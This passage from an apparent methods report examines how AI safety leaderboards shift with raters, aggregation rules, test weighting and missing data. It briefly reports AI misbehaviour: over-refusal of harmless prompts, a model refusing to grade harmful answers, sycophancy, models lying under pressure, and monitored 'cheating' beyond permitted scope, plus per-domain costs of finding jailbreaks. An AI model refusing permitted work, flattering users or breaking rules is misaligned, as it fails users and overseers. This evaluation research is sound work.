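*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found that disagreement between groups of raters depended on the type of harm. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 prompt-image pairs that other groups marked safe. Generation Z raters also flagged more bias than older groups, but age made little difference for violent or explicit images.

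DICES and the image study both measure safety, but neither shows a ranking of models changing with the raters. The ranking can change only if the models fail in different ways. If one model's failures are mostly biased remarks and another's are mostly violent content, the mix of raters could easily determine which model looks safer.

### The weights inside a pooled ranking

In this invented example, two groups of raters each judge answers from models A and B:

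| | Model A judged unsafe | Model B judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Group 2 | 8% | 3% |
| Pooled, 800 verdicts from group 1 and 200 from group 2 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Each group given half the weight | 5.0% | 3.5% |

Model A ranks as safer whenever group 2 supplies less than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the verdicts. That share depends on who took part, so the groups can be weighted unequally without anyone choosing the weights.

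Bradley–Terry and Elo both give more weight to people who vote more often. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that repeating a comparison adds the same term to the fit again, so its influence grows roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions. Someone who votes 50 times counts about 50 times as much as someone who votes once. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,109 Arena votes in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*. Of these, 71% were on English prompts, so a single ranking of those votes mostly describes English use.

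Reweighting replaces these accidental weights with ones the evaluator chooses. The evaluator divides each group's share of the population by its share of the verdicts, then multiplies that group's verdicts by the result. If the two groups in the example are equally large in the population, group 1's verdicts get a weight of 0.625 and group 2's a weight of 2.5. This reduces precision, because the 1,000 verdicts on each model then carry about as much information as 640 verdicts split evenly between the groups. The evaluator also has to decide which population to use. A hospital might choose its patients, while a regulator might choose the whole country.

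### How PRISM ranked its models

PRISM is the main study of how rankings vary with the people who judge, though it concerns preference. Kirk and colleagues turned the slider scores into pairwise comparisons and combined them with a method called rank centrality:

1. For each pair of models, calculate the share of comparisons that each one won. Scores within 5 points of each other count as a tie, which enters the data as one win for each side.
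2. Start at any model and pick a challenger at random, with every other model equally likely.
3. Move to the challenger with a probability equal to its share of wins against the current model. Otherwise, stay.
4. Repeat many times. The share of time spent at each model settles down, and this is the model's score.

In the earlier example comparing win rates with Bradley–Terry, A beat C in 80% of their comparisons, B beat A in 60%, and B beat C in 90%. Starting from A, the walk has a 50% chance of drawing B as the challenger and then a 60% chance of moving to it, so the chance of going from A to B in one step is 30%. Over many steps, the walk spends about 57% of its time at B, 36% at A and 8% at C. Bradley–Terry gave the same order. When a single strength per model explains the results exactly, the time spent at each model is proportional to e^θ, so the two methods agree.

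The calculation uses only the share of wins within each pair, so a pair compared 200 times has no more influence than one compared 10 times. This differs from the Markov-chain method in "Ranking Unraveled", which chose each step from the comparisons that had taken place. However, it doesn't equalise the influence of individual participants. For its main results, PRISM used a subset of 1,246 participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation (on any topic, about the participant's values, or about a controversial subject).

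### Different people, different order

The ranking changed with both the participants and the topic. Among participants in Asia, Llama 7B fell 7 places from its overall rank, and among those in Africa, Mistral 7B rose 7. PaLM 2 fell 4 places among those in the United States. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. HUMAINE similarly found that rankings shifted between age groups in a later set of models.

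Some of this movement is noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores spread almost evenly over the ten leading models, so nearly any of them could have come first. The planned British and American samples took at least 600 of the 1,500 places in the study, leaving at most 900 for all other regions combined. The study's chart also highlights each model's largest rise and fall, and the largest of many noisy changes will usually look large. A shift of 7 ranks in one region is a reason to collect more data there, but by itself it's weak evidence that people in that region want something different.

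Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could rank lower in a region because people there asked about things it handled badly. Balancing the types of conversation removes only part of this effect.

An appendix to the study compares rank centrality with Elo, Bradley–Terry, average win rate, mean score and other rules, using the same raters. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable, but positions in the middle moved. Kendall's tau between the rankings ranged from 0.8 to 1. With 21 models, 0.8 means that about 21 of the 210 pairs are in opposite orders. Changing the tie threshold also moved the middle of the ranking more than the ends. Kirk and colleagues recommend a threshold of 5 to 10 points, partly because people's scores for identical answers differed slightly.

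They also varied the regularisation, which shrinks the differences between models by giving each one some imaginary wins at the start. Each pair had about 168 real comparisons in the balanced subset, so the usual setting of one win for each side would move a 60% win rate only to 59.9%. Even 100 wins, the highest setting they tried, would leave it at about 54.6%.

### Two charges against Bradley–Terry

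Khalaf and colleagues make two objections to Bradley–Terry that hold even with unlimited votes. A model that beats every other model head to head need not rank first, and adding near-copies of one model can change the order of the rest. Both appear in this invented example, in which every pair meets 100 times:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B | B won 60, A won 40 |
| A and C | A won 90, C won 10 |
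| B and C | B won 75, C won 25 |

B has 135 wins, A has 130 and C has 35. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, so B comes first. If C's developer enters a second version that performs identically, A has 220 wins and B has 210, so A moves into first place. B still beats A, C and the copy head-to-head, and the copy provides no new information about A or B.

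The copy changes the ranking because A beats C by a wider margin than Bradley–Terry can explain with one strength per model, and each copy repeats that result. If Bradley–Terry described the votes exactly, copies would not change the ranking. An evaluator can put B back in first place by giving the copies together the weight of one model.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding copies of an agent can distort the gaps between Elo ratings even when the ranking stays the same. In its example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, A's Elo rating is only 98 points above C's, which implies that A will win 63% of their contests. The true 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 points.

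Near-copies of the same model are common in practice. The 23 Arena models that Khalaf and colleagues analysed include Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, each with and without extended thinking.

Neither criticism applies to a ranking by failure rate if the same raters label every model's answers to the same prompts. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' failure rates. The model with the lowest rate also fails less often than each other model on the prompts where only one of the two failed. The criticisms therefore apply to preference votes and direct judgements of which answer is safer, where a model's result depends on which model it is compared with.

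### Maximal and robust lotteries

A maximal lottery avoids both problems by giving up the single score. It assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities loses to no rival more than half the time. The calculation uses the margin between each pair:

margin of i over j = (wins for i − wins for j) / comparisons between them

If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If a model is copied, the copies share its probability and the other models' probabilities stay the same. Lanctot and colleagues also value the method because a lottery that is best for each of two groups of raters is still best when the groups merge. No voting rule that always picks a definite winner can guarantee this and also always choose the model that beats all the others when there is one.

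Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method's weakness with three models and two groups of voters. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree about 1 against 2 and about 2 against 3, but 80% of them prefer 3 to 1, which makes a cycle. Working out the lottery for different mixtures of the two groups gives:

| Share of English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
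|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A shift of two percentage points in the mix of raters raises model 3's probability from zero to nearly half. A robust lottery guards against this by using the probabilities with the best worst-case result over a range of possible mixtures. If any mixture is possible, the robust lottery here picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third of the time. It then wins at least 40% of the time against any model, in either group of raters. Always choosing model 1 would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

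On the Arena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Khalaf and colleagues grouped the votes by the language of the prompt, the robust version spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes left out of the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones.

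The evidence that language groups prefer different models is weaker. For the pair of models with the most disagreement, English voters preferred Opus 4 while Chinese, Polish and Russian voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash. But this result is based on 5 Chinese, 17 Polish and 10 Russian comparisons, and the researchers picked the pair from 253 possible pairs.

A lottery is of little use to someone who must name the safest model, and few hospitals would assign patients' questions to models at random. But the models with positive probability make a reasonable shortlist. Lanctot and colleagues turn lotteries into a ranking by placing those models in the top tier, removing them and repeating the calculation on the rest.

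### Giving each large group a model near the top

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, keeps the ranked list but changes what it should achieve. In one hypothetical population, 60% of people rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. Bradley–Terry ranks them a to f, so someone in the majority who tries the top three finds a good model, but someone in the minority finds only models they dislike.

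They then construct a second population that produces the same pairwise results, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. The same top three suits that population well. To tell the two populations apart, an evaluator would need to know which votes came from the same person, and a file that records only two models and a winner for each vote doesn't include this.

Under their standard, local stability, a list of the top k models is stable unless more than 1/k of the people prefer the same excluded model to all k of them. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of a, b and c. That is more than a third, so the top three isn't stable.

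Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm builds a stable list by adding models in rounds, each time looking for ones that suit people whom the earlier choices served badly. They tested it on simulated voters whose tastes clustered around 20 categories of Arena prompts. With the most tightly clustered tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five. With looser clusters it was unstable only for the top five, and with the loosest it was always stable. The algorithm's rankings were stable in every case. The method chooses each comparison based on a person's earlier answers, so evaluators can't apply it to votes already collected.

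The conference's summary of *Pluralistic Leaderboards* mentions people who value safety and caution as one group that a single score may misrepresent. Local stability could bring such a group's favourite into the top few. But it doesn't limit which model comes first, because for a list of one it allows 100% of people to be unhappy. It also uses only preferences, so the favourite it promotes may not be safe.

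### Why publish a single ranking all the same

A company that buys one model for all its staff has to weigh their interests against one another. A single ranking with published weights makes this weighing visible, whereas with ten rankings each reader has to do it by instinct. Separate rankings also divide the data, so each may rest on little of it, as with the PRISM samples of 100 people. In the United States, the model that PRISM participants chose most often won only 45% of the times it appeared, usually beside three others, so no method of combining the ratings would have produced a model that most people preferred.

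Disagreement between groups should count more for some safety questions than others. A mixture of cleaning products that produces toxic gas is dangerous whatever the rater's age or country, so a group that calls it safe is wrong, and counting its view would make the ranking worse. A model's malicious code may also harm people who don't use the model. Disagreement matters more when the question is whether a remark is demeaning, since the people it describes may know something that others don't. An evaluator could therefore use specialists' verdicts for factual hazards and weighted ratings from different groups for bias and offence.

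A single ranking can also protect minorities by scoring each model on its failure rate in the group that judges it most harshly. In the example with two groups, A would score 8% and B 4%, so B would rank as safer regardless of the groups' sizes. However, a small group's failure rate can be high by chance and determine the model's score. Requiring a minimum number of verdicts from every group would reduce that risk, as would shrinking each group's rate toward the model's overall rate before taking the highest.

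## Combining several safety tests into one ranking

A model can refuse nearly every dangerous request and still flatter its users or repeat stereotypes. Evaluators therefore run several tests and must combine the results to get a single ranking. The method they use to combine them can change the order of the models, even when everyone agrees on the individual test scores.

### How public rankings combine tests

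The Risk Index from CAIS covers dangerous virology questions, attacks on AI agents, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful play in text games. HELM Safety, by Kaiyom and colleagues, covers social bias, three sets of harmful requests, and a test that also penalises refusing harmless requests. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines a safety score based on 57 datasets with a capability score.

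*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

| Ranking | Rule | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Index (late 2025) | Mean of six scores from 0 to 100, lower is safer | Claude Opus 4.5 first with 33.6, Gemini 3 Pro ninth |
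| HELM Safety (November 2024) | Mean of five scores from 0 to 1, higher is safer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of 24 |
| Libra-Leaderboard (December 2024) | Distance from perfect safety and capability | Claude 3.5 Haiku first of 26 |
| AI Security Leaderboard (July 2026) | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (over $14,000), Gemini 3.1 Pro (under $300), Grok 4.5 ($58) |
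| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026) | A separate list for each test | GPT-6.2 Astra first on cheating |

The first three orders date from each ranking's launch and cover older models, so they are more useful as examples of method than as advice. The $14,000 figure is a minimum, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of the two models it ranked highest. Its results don't show which of the two is safer.

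### The mean and the worst case

Suppose model P fails on 1% of the prompts in test 1 and 9% in test 2, while model Q fails on 6% in both. Four reasonable rules split evenly over which is safer:

| Rule | P | Q | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 3% | 6% | P |
| Mean | 5% | 6% | P |
| Root mean square (square root of the average square) | 6.4% | 6% | Q |
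| Worst test | 9% | 6% | Q |

The mean is a suitable way to combine ratings for ordinary use. If requests are split evenly between the two kinds, P will give 50 unsafe answers in 1,000 and Q will give 60. The worst-case rating is more suitable when the user is an attacker, who can choose the kind of request that works best.

Scores from EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* show the same conflict in practice. GPT-5.5 scores 59, 100 and 68, and GPT-5.4 scores 60, 100 and 64. GPT-5.5 leads by 76 to 75 on the overall score, which matches the mean, but GPT-5.4 leads by 60 to 59 on the worst score. Both margins are about one point, so it is reasonable to treat the two models as tied.

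A similar choice arises with FAR.AI's figures for the cost of breaking a model. It cost $58 to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, but only $24 to find one that worked for cyberattacks. Someone who only wants to write malicious code doesn't need the general attack. A model that cost $100 to break in every domain but $10 in its weakest one would rank as safer than Grok if we compared the cost of general attacks, but less safe if we compared the cost of attacks on a single domain.

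The worst result is also more sensitive to chance. If a model's true failure rate is 5% on each of six tests, its worst observed rate will average about 8% with 100 prompts per test and about 5.9% with 1,000. Ranking by worst result therefore penalises models with less data, as well as models that took more tests. Shrinkage reduces the problem, as it does for small groups of raters.

Libra-Leaderboard's rule falls between the mean and the worst case. With a safety score x and a capability score y, both from 0 to 1, it is:

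combined score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The combined score is 1 minus the root mean square of the two scores' shortfalls from 1, so one large shortfall counts heavily. A model with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.64, while a model with two scores of 0.7 gets 0.70, although the average is 0.7 in each case. Q scores narrowly higher than P on their safe-answer rates, at 0.940 to 0.936.

Li and colleagues chose the rule to reward balance between safety and capability, but high capability can still make up for low safety. A model with 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for capability scores 0.71, which places it above a model with 0.7 on both. The ranking therefore reflects overall quality, and a less safe model can come first.

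### Mean win rate

Another approach uses only the order of the models on each test. An evaluator calculates the share of the other models that each model beats on a test, then averages those shares across tests. This avoids comparing scores on different scales, but the result depends on which other models were tested.

In this invented example, the figures are failure rates:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
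|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Q | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| R | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| S | 9% | 12% | 6% |

If only P and Q are compared, P wins two of the three tests and ranks first. When R and S are added, P beats all three rivals on each of tests 1 and 2 but none on test 3, so its mean win rate is 6/9. Q beats two rivals on each of tests 1 and 2 and all three on test 3, which gives it 7/9 and first place.

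R and S are less safe than Q on every test, so neither could be the safest model, but whether they are included determines which model ranks safest. Adding copies of a model could reorder a Bradley–Terry ranking for much the same reason. The mean failure rates stay at 4.0% for P and 4.3% for Q regardless of which other models are included.

Mean win rate also ignores the size of each difference. If every model fails on about 1% of the prompts in one test, chance differences on that test affect the ranking as much as large, real differences on another.

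### Four tests on the same models

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four benchmarks and studied how much the results depended on the test conditions. BBQ has questions about social bias, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. A sycophancy test checks whether models agree with a user's stated opinion. The refusal test has 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

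Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work into several steps. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed the 60,112 that remained after removing empty or invalid records.

The table shows the share of direct answers that counted as safe. The columns for bias and truthfulness and for refusals are approximate because they come from subtracting some of the study's published totals from others.

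| Model | All answers | Bias and truthfulness | Sycophancy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | 94% | no data | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 95% | 49.0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 88% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 84% | 32.2% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 83% | 34.6% | 66% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 80% | 11.0% | 82% |

The "all answers" column pools every question, so tests with more questions count more. BBQ and TruthfulQA make up 62% of the weight, and GPT-5.2 ranks just ahead of Mistral there. If each of the four tests gets a quarter of the weight, Mistral moves ahead, with about 70% to GPT-5.2's 68%.

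Opus is safer than the four models below it in every column, so it ranks above them however an evaluator weights the columns. If one model leads in every column, the weights affect only the places below it, so an evaluator can check for this before debating weights.

### Putting tests on a common scale

All five models with complete results did worst on sycophancy, so ranking them by their worst test would rank them by sycophancy alone. That would happen because the sycophancy test was the hardest, not because sycophancy does the most harm.

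Tests of the same danger can also differ in difficulty. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful biology prompts in the SciKnowEval benchmark, but only 15% did so in SOSBench-Bio. A model that refuses 80% of prompts therefore stands out more on SOSBench-Bio than on SciKnowEval.

In a plain average, the tests on which models' scores differ most have the most influence on the ranking. Directly prompted models in Gringras's study were 38.0 points apart on sycophancy but only 6.6 points apart on BBQ. One of EuroSafeAI's three scores is 100 for each of its first five models, so it raises all their averages but can't affect their order.

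A common remedy is min–max rescaling, which gives the safest model on each test a 0 and the least safe a 1, and places the others in proportion. This gives the tests equal ranges, but makes the result depend on the most extreme models. In the first example, P fails on 1% of test 1 and 9% of test 2, while Q fails on 6% of each. If a third model fails on 51% of test 1 and 10% of test 2, the rescaled averages are 0.38 for P and 0.05 for Q, so Q ranks as safer. If the third model instead fails on 7% of test 1 and 56% of test 2, the averages are 0.03 for P and 0.42 for Q, so P ranks as safer.

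Rescaling also magnifies noise. If six models score within one percentage point of each other on a test, min–max rescaling stretches that small gap across the whole range.

Fixed limits are a better reference for safety. Suppose an evaluator accepts failure rates of up to 2% on test 1 and 10% on test 2, and divides each model's rate by the limit for that test. P scores 0.5 and 0.9, which is within both limits. Q scores 3.0 and 0.6, so it exceeds the limit on test 1. P now wins even by the worst-case rule, and adding a new model can't change that result. The evaluator has to defend the limits, but they don't depend on which models are in the table.

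### Choosing weights

Giving every test equal weight is also a judgement about how much each kind of harm matters. In the Risk Index, a 12-point improvement on overconfidence lowers the average by 2 points, the same as a 12-point improvement on dangerous virology questions. In HELM Safety, a benchmark with 100 prompts has the same weight as BBQ, which has 58,492 questions.

Yu and colleagues recommend working out risk from both the likelihood and the severity of harm. They also suggest adjusting benchmark results for how often each kind of request occurs in real use, and calculate that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the risk this implies. For a ranking, that would mean adding up the following for every kind of request:

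expected harm = frequency of the request × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose requests like those in test 2 are a tenth as common as those in test 1. P then causes less expected harm than Q unless a failure on test 2 is more than about 17 times as harmful as one on test 1. An evaluator may not know the true ratio of harms but can often say whether it is nearer 2 or 200, which is enough to rank P and Q.

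If plausible ratios fall on both sides of 17, the evaluator should report that the ranking depends on this judgement. Publishing the score for each test lets readers apply their own weights.

### When a model is missing a test

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first in the "all answers" column partly because it has no result on sycophancy, the hardest test. On the three tests both models took, Opus scored about 94% and Gemini 89.6%. To match Opus across all four, Gemini would have needed about 67% on sycophancy, well above the highest score of 49.0%.

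When a model is missing a test score, calculating whether any plausible score would change the ranking is often more useful than guessing the score. If none would, the missing score matters little. Otherwise, the evaluator can rank the models on the tests they share, or give the model with the missing score a range of possible ranks. Averaging the available scores gives developers a reason to avoid tests on which they expect to do badly.

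Grades for individual answers can also be missing, and they are rarely missing at random. Kaiyom and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to grade harmful answers when they tested it as a judge. It graded only 72.8% of one model's answers to a set of harmful requests, while GPT-4o graded all of them. Leaving out the ungraded answers would have made the most dangerous models look safer, so the researchers used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges.

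Some answers in Gringras's multiple-choice tests didn't contain a readable choice. Counting these as unsafe puts Mistral ahead of DeepSeek, by 71.6% to 71.3%. Leaving them out puts DeepSeek ahead, by 73.6% to 72.6%. Neither treatment is always right, since an unreadable answer may be a harmless formatting fault or a real failure for someone who needs an answer.

Tests with similar names may not be comparable, so it is risky to fill gaps with results from other organisations. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. An automated monitor looks for these cases and may miss some, so the institute treats its rates as lower limits. A different monitor could give the same model a different rate.

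Even the same test can give different results. Gringras's essay *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes an exercise in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test. The scores differed because the institutes used different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting answers.

### Would other tests give the same order?

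A composite is usually meant to describe more than the tests it contains. Gringras estimated how well the average would carry over to other tests and scaffolds of the same kind, using generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement. Its coefficient is:

G = V / (V + E)

V is the variance in models' true average safety across all the tests and scaffolds that an evaluator might have used. E is the variance that comes from the particular tests and scaffolds used. A value of 1 means that the differences between models would be the same with another selection of tests and scaffolds, while a value of 0 means that the averages can't be used to predict how the models would compare on another selection.

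The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. If the estimate is right, true differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the choice of tests and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points.

A simpler formula helps explain why the estimate is low. If k tests have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their mean is about:

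kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For four tests, a reliability of 0.251 corresponds to an average correlation between tests of only about 0.08. At that correlation, a composite would need roughly 28 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7. Gringras's own projection is a reliability of 0.51 for 12 tests and eight scaffolds.

These numbers are very uncertain because they rest on only five models. Gemini was left out because it had no sycophancy results. Leaving out the sycophancy test instead of Gemini raises the estimate to 0.58, but the lower limit is still zero. Four tests and five models are too few to show that a safety composite is reliable, though the study doesn't prove that one is worthless. This uncertainty is reason enough not to base a decision to release a model on the average alone.

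Opus leads GPT-5.2 by about 12 points over some 2,600 questions, far more than chance would produce, so a low G doesn't mean that the scores on these four tests are mostly noise. That result is useful to someone who cares about exactly these four behaviours, in these proportions, but not to someone who wants to know which model is safer at handling chemical weapons requests. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, and warns that this may have favoured Opus in ways that only an independent replication could rule out.

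The first version of the study made a stronger claim. Gringras's essay reported a G of 0.000 and said that safety rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. That version included 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those answers scored 6.0% for direct answers, which put Gemini 3 Pro last for sycophancy, although it was one of the strongest models on the other tests.

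With those answers removed, most of the reversals occur below first place. Among the five models with complete results, GPT-5.2 ranks second on bias and truthfulness but last on refusals, while Llama 4 ranks last on bias and truthfulness but second on refusals.

In the revised study, the choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold for 0.5%. Much of the benchmark effect has little to do with ranking, because a harder test can lower every model's score without changing their order. The more relevant comparison is between the 1.5% that comes from consistent differences between models and the 1.9% that comes from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than others. The choice of test therefore matters at least as much to the order as general differences between the models.

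Scaffolds can also change the ranking. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a task into smaller questions, answers them separately and combines the answers. Among the five complete models, this scaffold cut Opus's lead from about 12 points to 2 and moved Llama 4 from last to second. Much of the effect may come from the test format, since the separate steps usually left out the multiple-choice options. On 200 bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of five models, and none for Llama 4.

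Question format can affect which model ranks first even without a scaffold. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best when models chose from a list, and Opus did best when models wrote their own answers. This reversal is uncertain, though, because Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% on the full set of 500 multiple-choice questions.

### Why refusals can still share one factor

Gringras's four tests measure different behaviours, whereas all the prompts in the multilingual jailbreak study tested refusal. A low correlation between the four tests therefore need not conflict with that study's finding that a single level of safety was enough. A model that refuses both fraud and weapons requests may still agree with whatever its user believes.

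In Gringras's study, three quarters of the prompts in the refusal test are harmless, so strict refusal can lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 refused 57.1% of the harmless prompts, which put it last on that test. Caution could make a model do very well on jailbreaks and badly on the refusal test.

A composite made only of refusal tests can be reliable without measuring safety in general. If four such tests had an average pairwise correlation of 0.8, their mean would have a reliability of 0.94, and combining them by another rule would probably change the ranking little. Adding tests of honesty or bias would cover more of what people mean by safety, but the ranking would then depend more on how the tests are weighted.

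Overlapping tests can also give one behaviour more weight than the evaluator intended. Three of HELM Safety's five tests consist of harmful requests or attacks, so they make up 60% of the overall score. Averaging those three scores first, then averaging the result with the scores from the bias test and the test that includes harmless requests, would reduce their share to a third.

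## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of method

Once evaluators have chosen their tests, raters and weights, they can usually still combine the judgements in more than one reasonable way. Five checks, in this order, show how much the ranking depends on that last choice:

1. Refit the ranking under every method that suits the data and the question.
2. Compare the resulting orders, and note separately whether first place changes.
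3. Resample whole prompts and raters to see how far the order moves by chance.
4. Give each model a rank interval.
5. Search for the smallest set of judgements whose removal changes the leader.

When two methods put different models first, resampling the data under a single method can show whether the data separate those models. If the models swap places in half of the resamples, the data can't separate them, and debating which method is better won't settle which model is safer.

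### Which methods to refit

All the methods should answer the same question. On the MOOVE platform, clinicians' preferences and their harmlessness scores gave almost unrelated rankings, but they measured different things, so that wasn't a failure of robustness. These are reasonable refits for each kind of data:

| Judgements | Refits worth trying |
|---|---|
| Scores on a scale | Mean, with and without an adjustment for rater severity |
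| Safe/unsafe verdicts | Failure rate, raw and with two or three prior strengths |
| Pairwise comparisons | Bradley–Terry, ordinary and reweighted, with ties dropped and with ties as half wins |
| Several tests | Mean failure rate, under each plausible set of weights |

Evaluators should write their list before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep whichever method favours the model they expected to win.

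Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that a ranking would survive a change of method. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, for example, is Bradley–Terry with a normal curve in place of the logistic one, and the two curves are so alike that the resulting rankings rarely differ.

Combining two treatments of ties, two weightings and three prior strengths gives 12 rankings. The evaluator chose these methods rather than sampling them at random, so if model A comes first in ten of the rankings, that doesn't mean it has an 83% chance of being the safest. It is more useful to look at what the two exceptions have in common. If both drop ties and use the weakest prior, A's lead depends on how the evaluator handles ties and sparse data.

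### Measuring how far two orders differ

Kendall's tau (τ) is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse, so it runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. In the earlier shrinkage example, X failed on 0 of 20 answers, Y on 20 of 2,000 and Z on 10 of 500. This table shows which model of each pair ranks as safer:

| Pair | Raw failure rate | Prior strength 10 | Prior strength 100 |
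|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | Y |
| X and Z | X | X | Z |
| Y and Z | Y | Y | Y |

With a prior strength of 10, two pairs keep their raw order and one reverses, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. With a prior strength of 100, one pair keeps its order and two reverse, so τ is −0.33.

Tau gives every pair the same weight, wherever it stands in the ranking. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and swapping the top two gives the same τ, 0.989, as swapping the bottom two. Moving the last model to first place, with the others kept in order, reverses 19 pairs and still leaves τ at 0.80. A high τ therefore can't show that the same model stays first, so the evaluator has to report first place separately.

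### Where the order held

*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) ranked AI models by their ability to build dashboards, which are interactive pages of charts. An AI judge compared the work of seven models on 120 tasks, with the human designers whose dashboards had inspired the tasks as an eighth competitor. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone–Mosteller and average win rate all ranked the eight in the same order.

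The design made it unlikely that Bradley–Terry and win rate would produce very different rankings, because the two methods always give the same order when every pair of competitors is compared equally often. Eight competitors form 28 pairs, and comparing every pair on every task would give 3,360 comparisons. The final ranking used 3,325, so each pair must have been compared nearly the same number of times.

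Other changes had more effect. When Wang and Deng replaced the judge with Gemini 3.1 Pro on a sample of 560 pairs of dashboards, the new ranking kept 26 of the 28 pairs of competitors in the same order (τ = 0.857). Some of that difference may be noise, since the sample had only about 20 comparisons for each pair.

A simulation in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar result. It took 50 items with a known order, compared every pair once with varying amounts of error, and ranked the items by Bradley–Terry, by total wins and by rank centrality, the random-walk method that PRISM used. All three methods recovered the true order better as the error fell, but at each level of error they did about equally well, so the quality of the data mattered much more than the method. Because every pair was again compared equally often, the result doesn't cover sparse or uneven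 data.

Pokharel and colleagues measured the quality of the comparisons by counting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A:

ζ = 1 − (cycles found / largest possible number of cycles)

Eight models form 56 groups of three, of which at most 20 can be cycles. If an evaluator finds 2 cycles, ζ is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. ζ is worth computing before any refit because, when every pair has one winner and there are no cycles, a single order fits every result and counting wins recovers it.

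A high ζ doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, though. The researchers also had three small language models decide which of two families was more vulnerable to homelessness. Llama's choices contained fewer cycles than Qwen's (ζ was 0.87 versus 0.79), but two runs with Qwen gave more similar rankings than two with Llama (τ was 0.93 versus 0.88). A high ζ doesn't rule out bias either. A judge who always favours the longer answer would produce no cycles if each model's answers had a fixed length.

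### Where the order moved

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment. They counted a win whenever one model answered a question correctly and another didn't, then fitted Bradley–Terry to the 633,252 wins. The resulting ranking nearly matched the ranking by average accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

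The paper points out one exception, Llama 3.1 405B, which ranks 24th by Bradley–Terry and, according to the text, 18th by average accuracy. But the paper's full table puts it 22nd by accuracy, a difference of two places, not six. Even that difference may not come from Bradley–Terry itself, because the average counts 16 types of equipment equally while the Bradley–Terry fit pools the questions.

The top model did change when the score measured money saved instead of accuracy. Experts had estimated how much money a correct response to each fault would save. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total estimated savings, at $3.13 to $4.82 million compared with $3.04 to $4.74 million for Opus. Weighting failures by severity could change the leader of a safety ranking in the same way.

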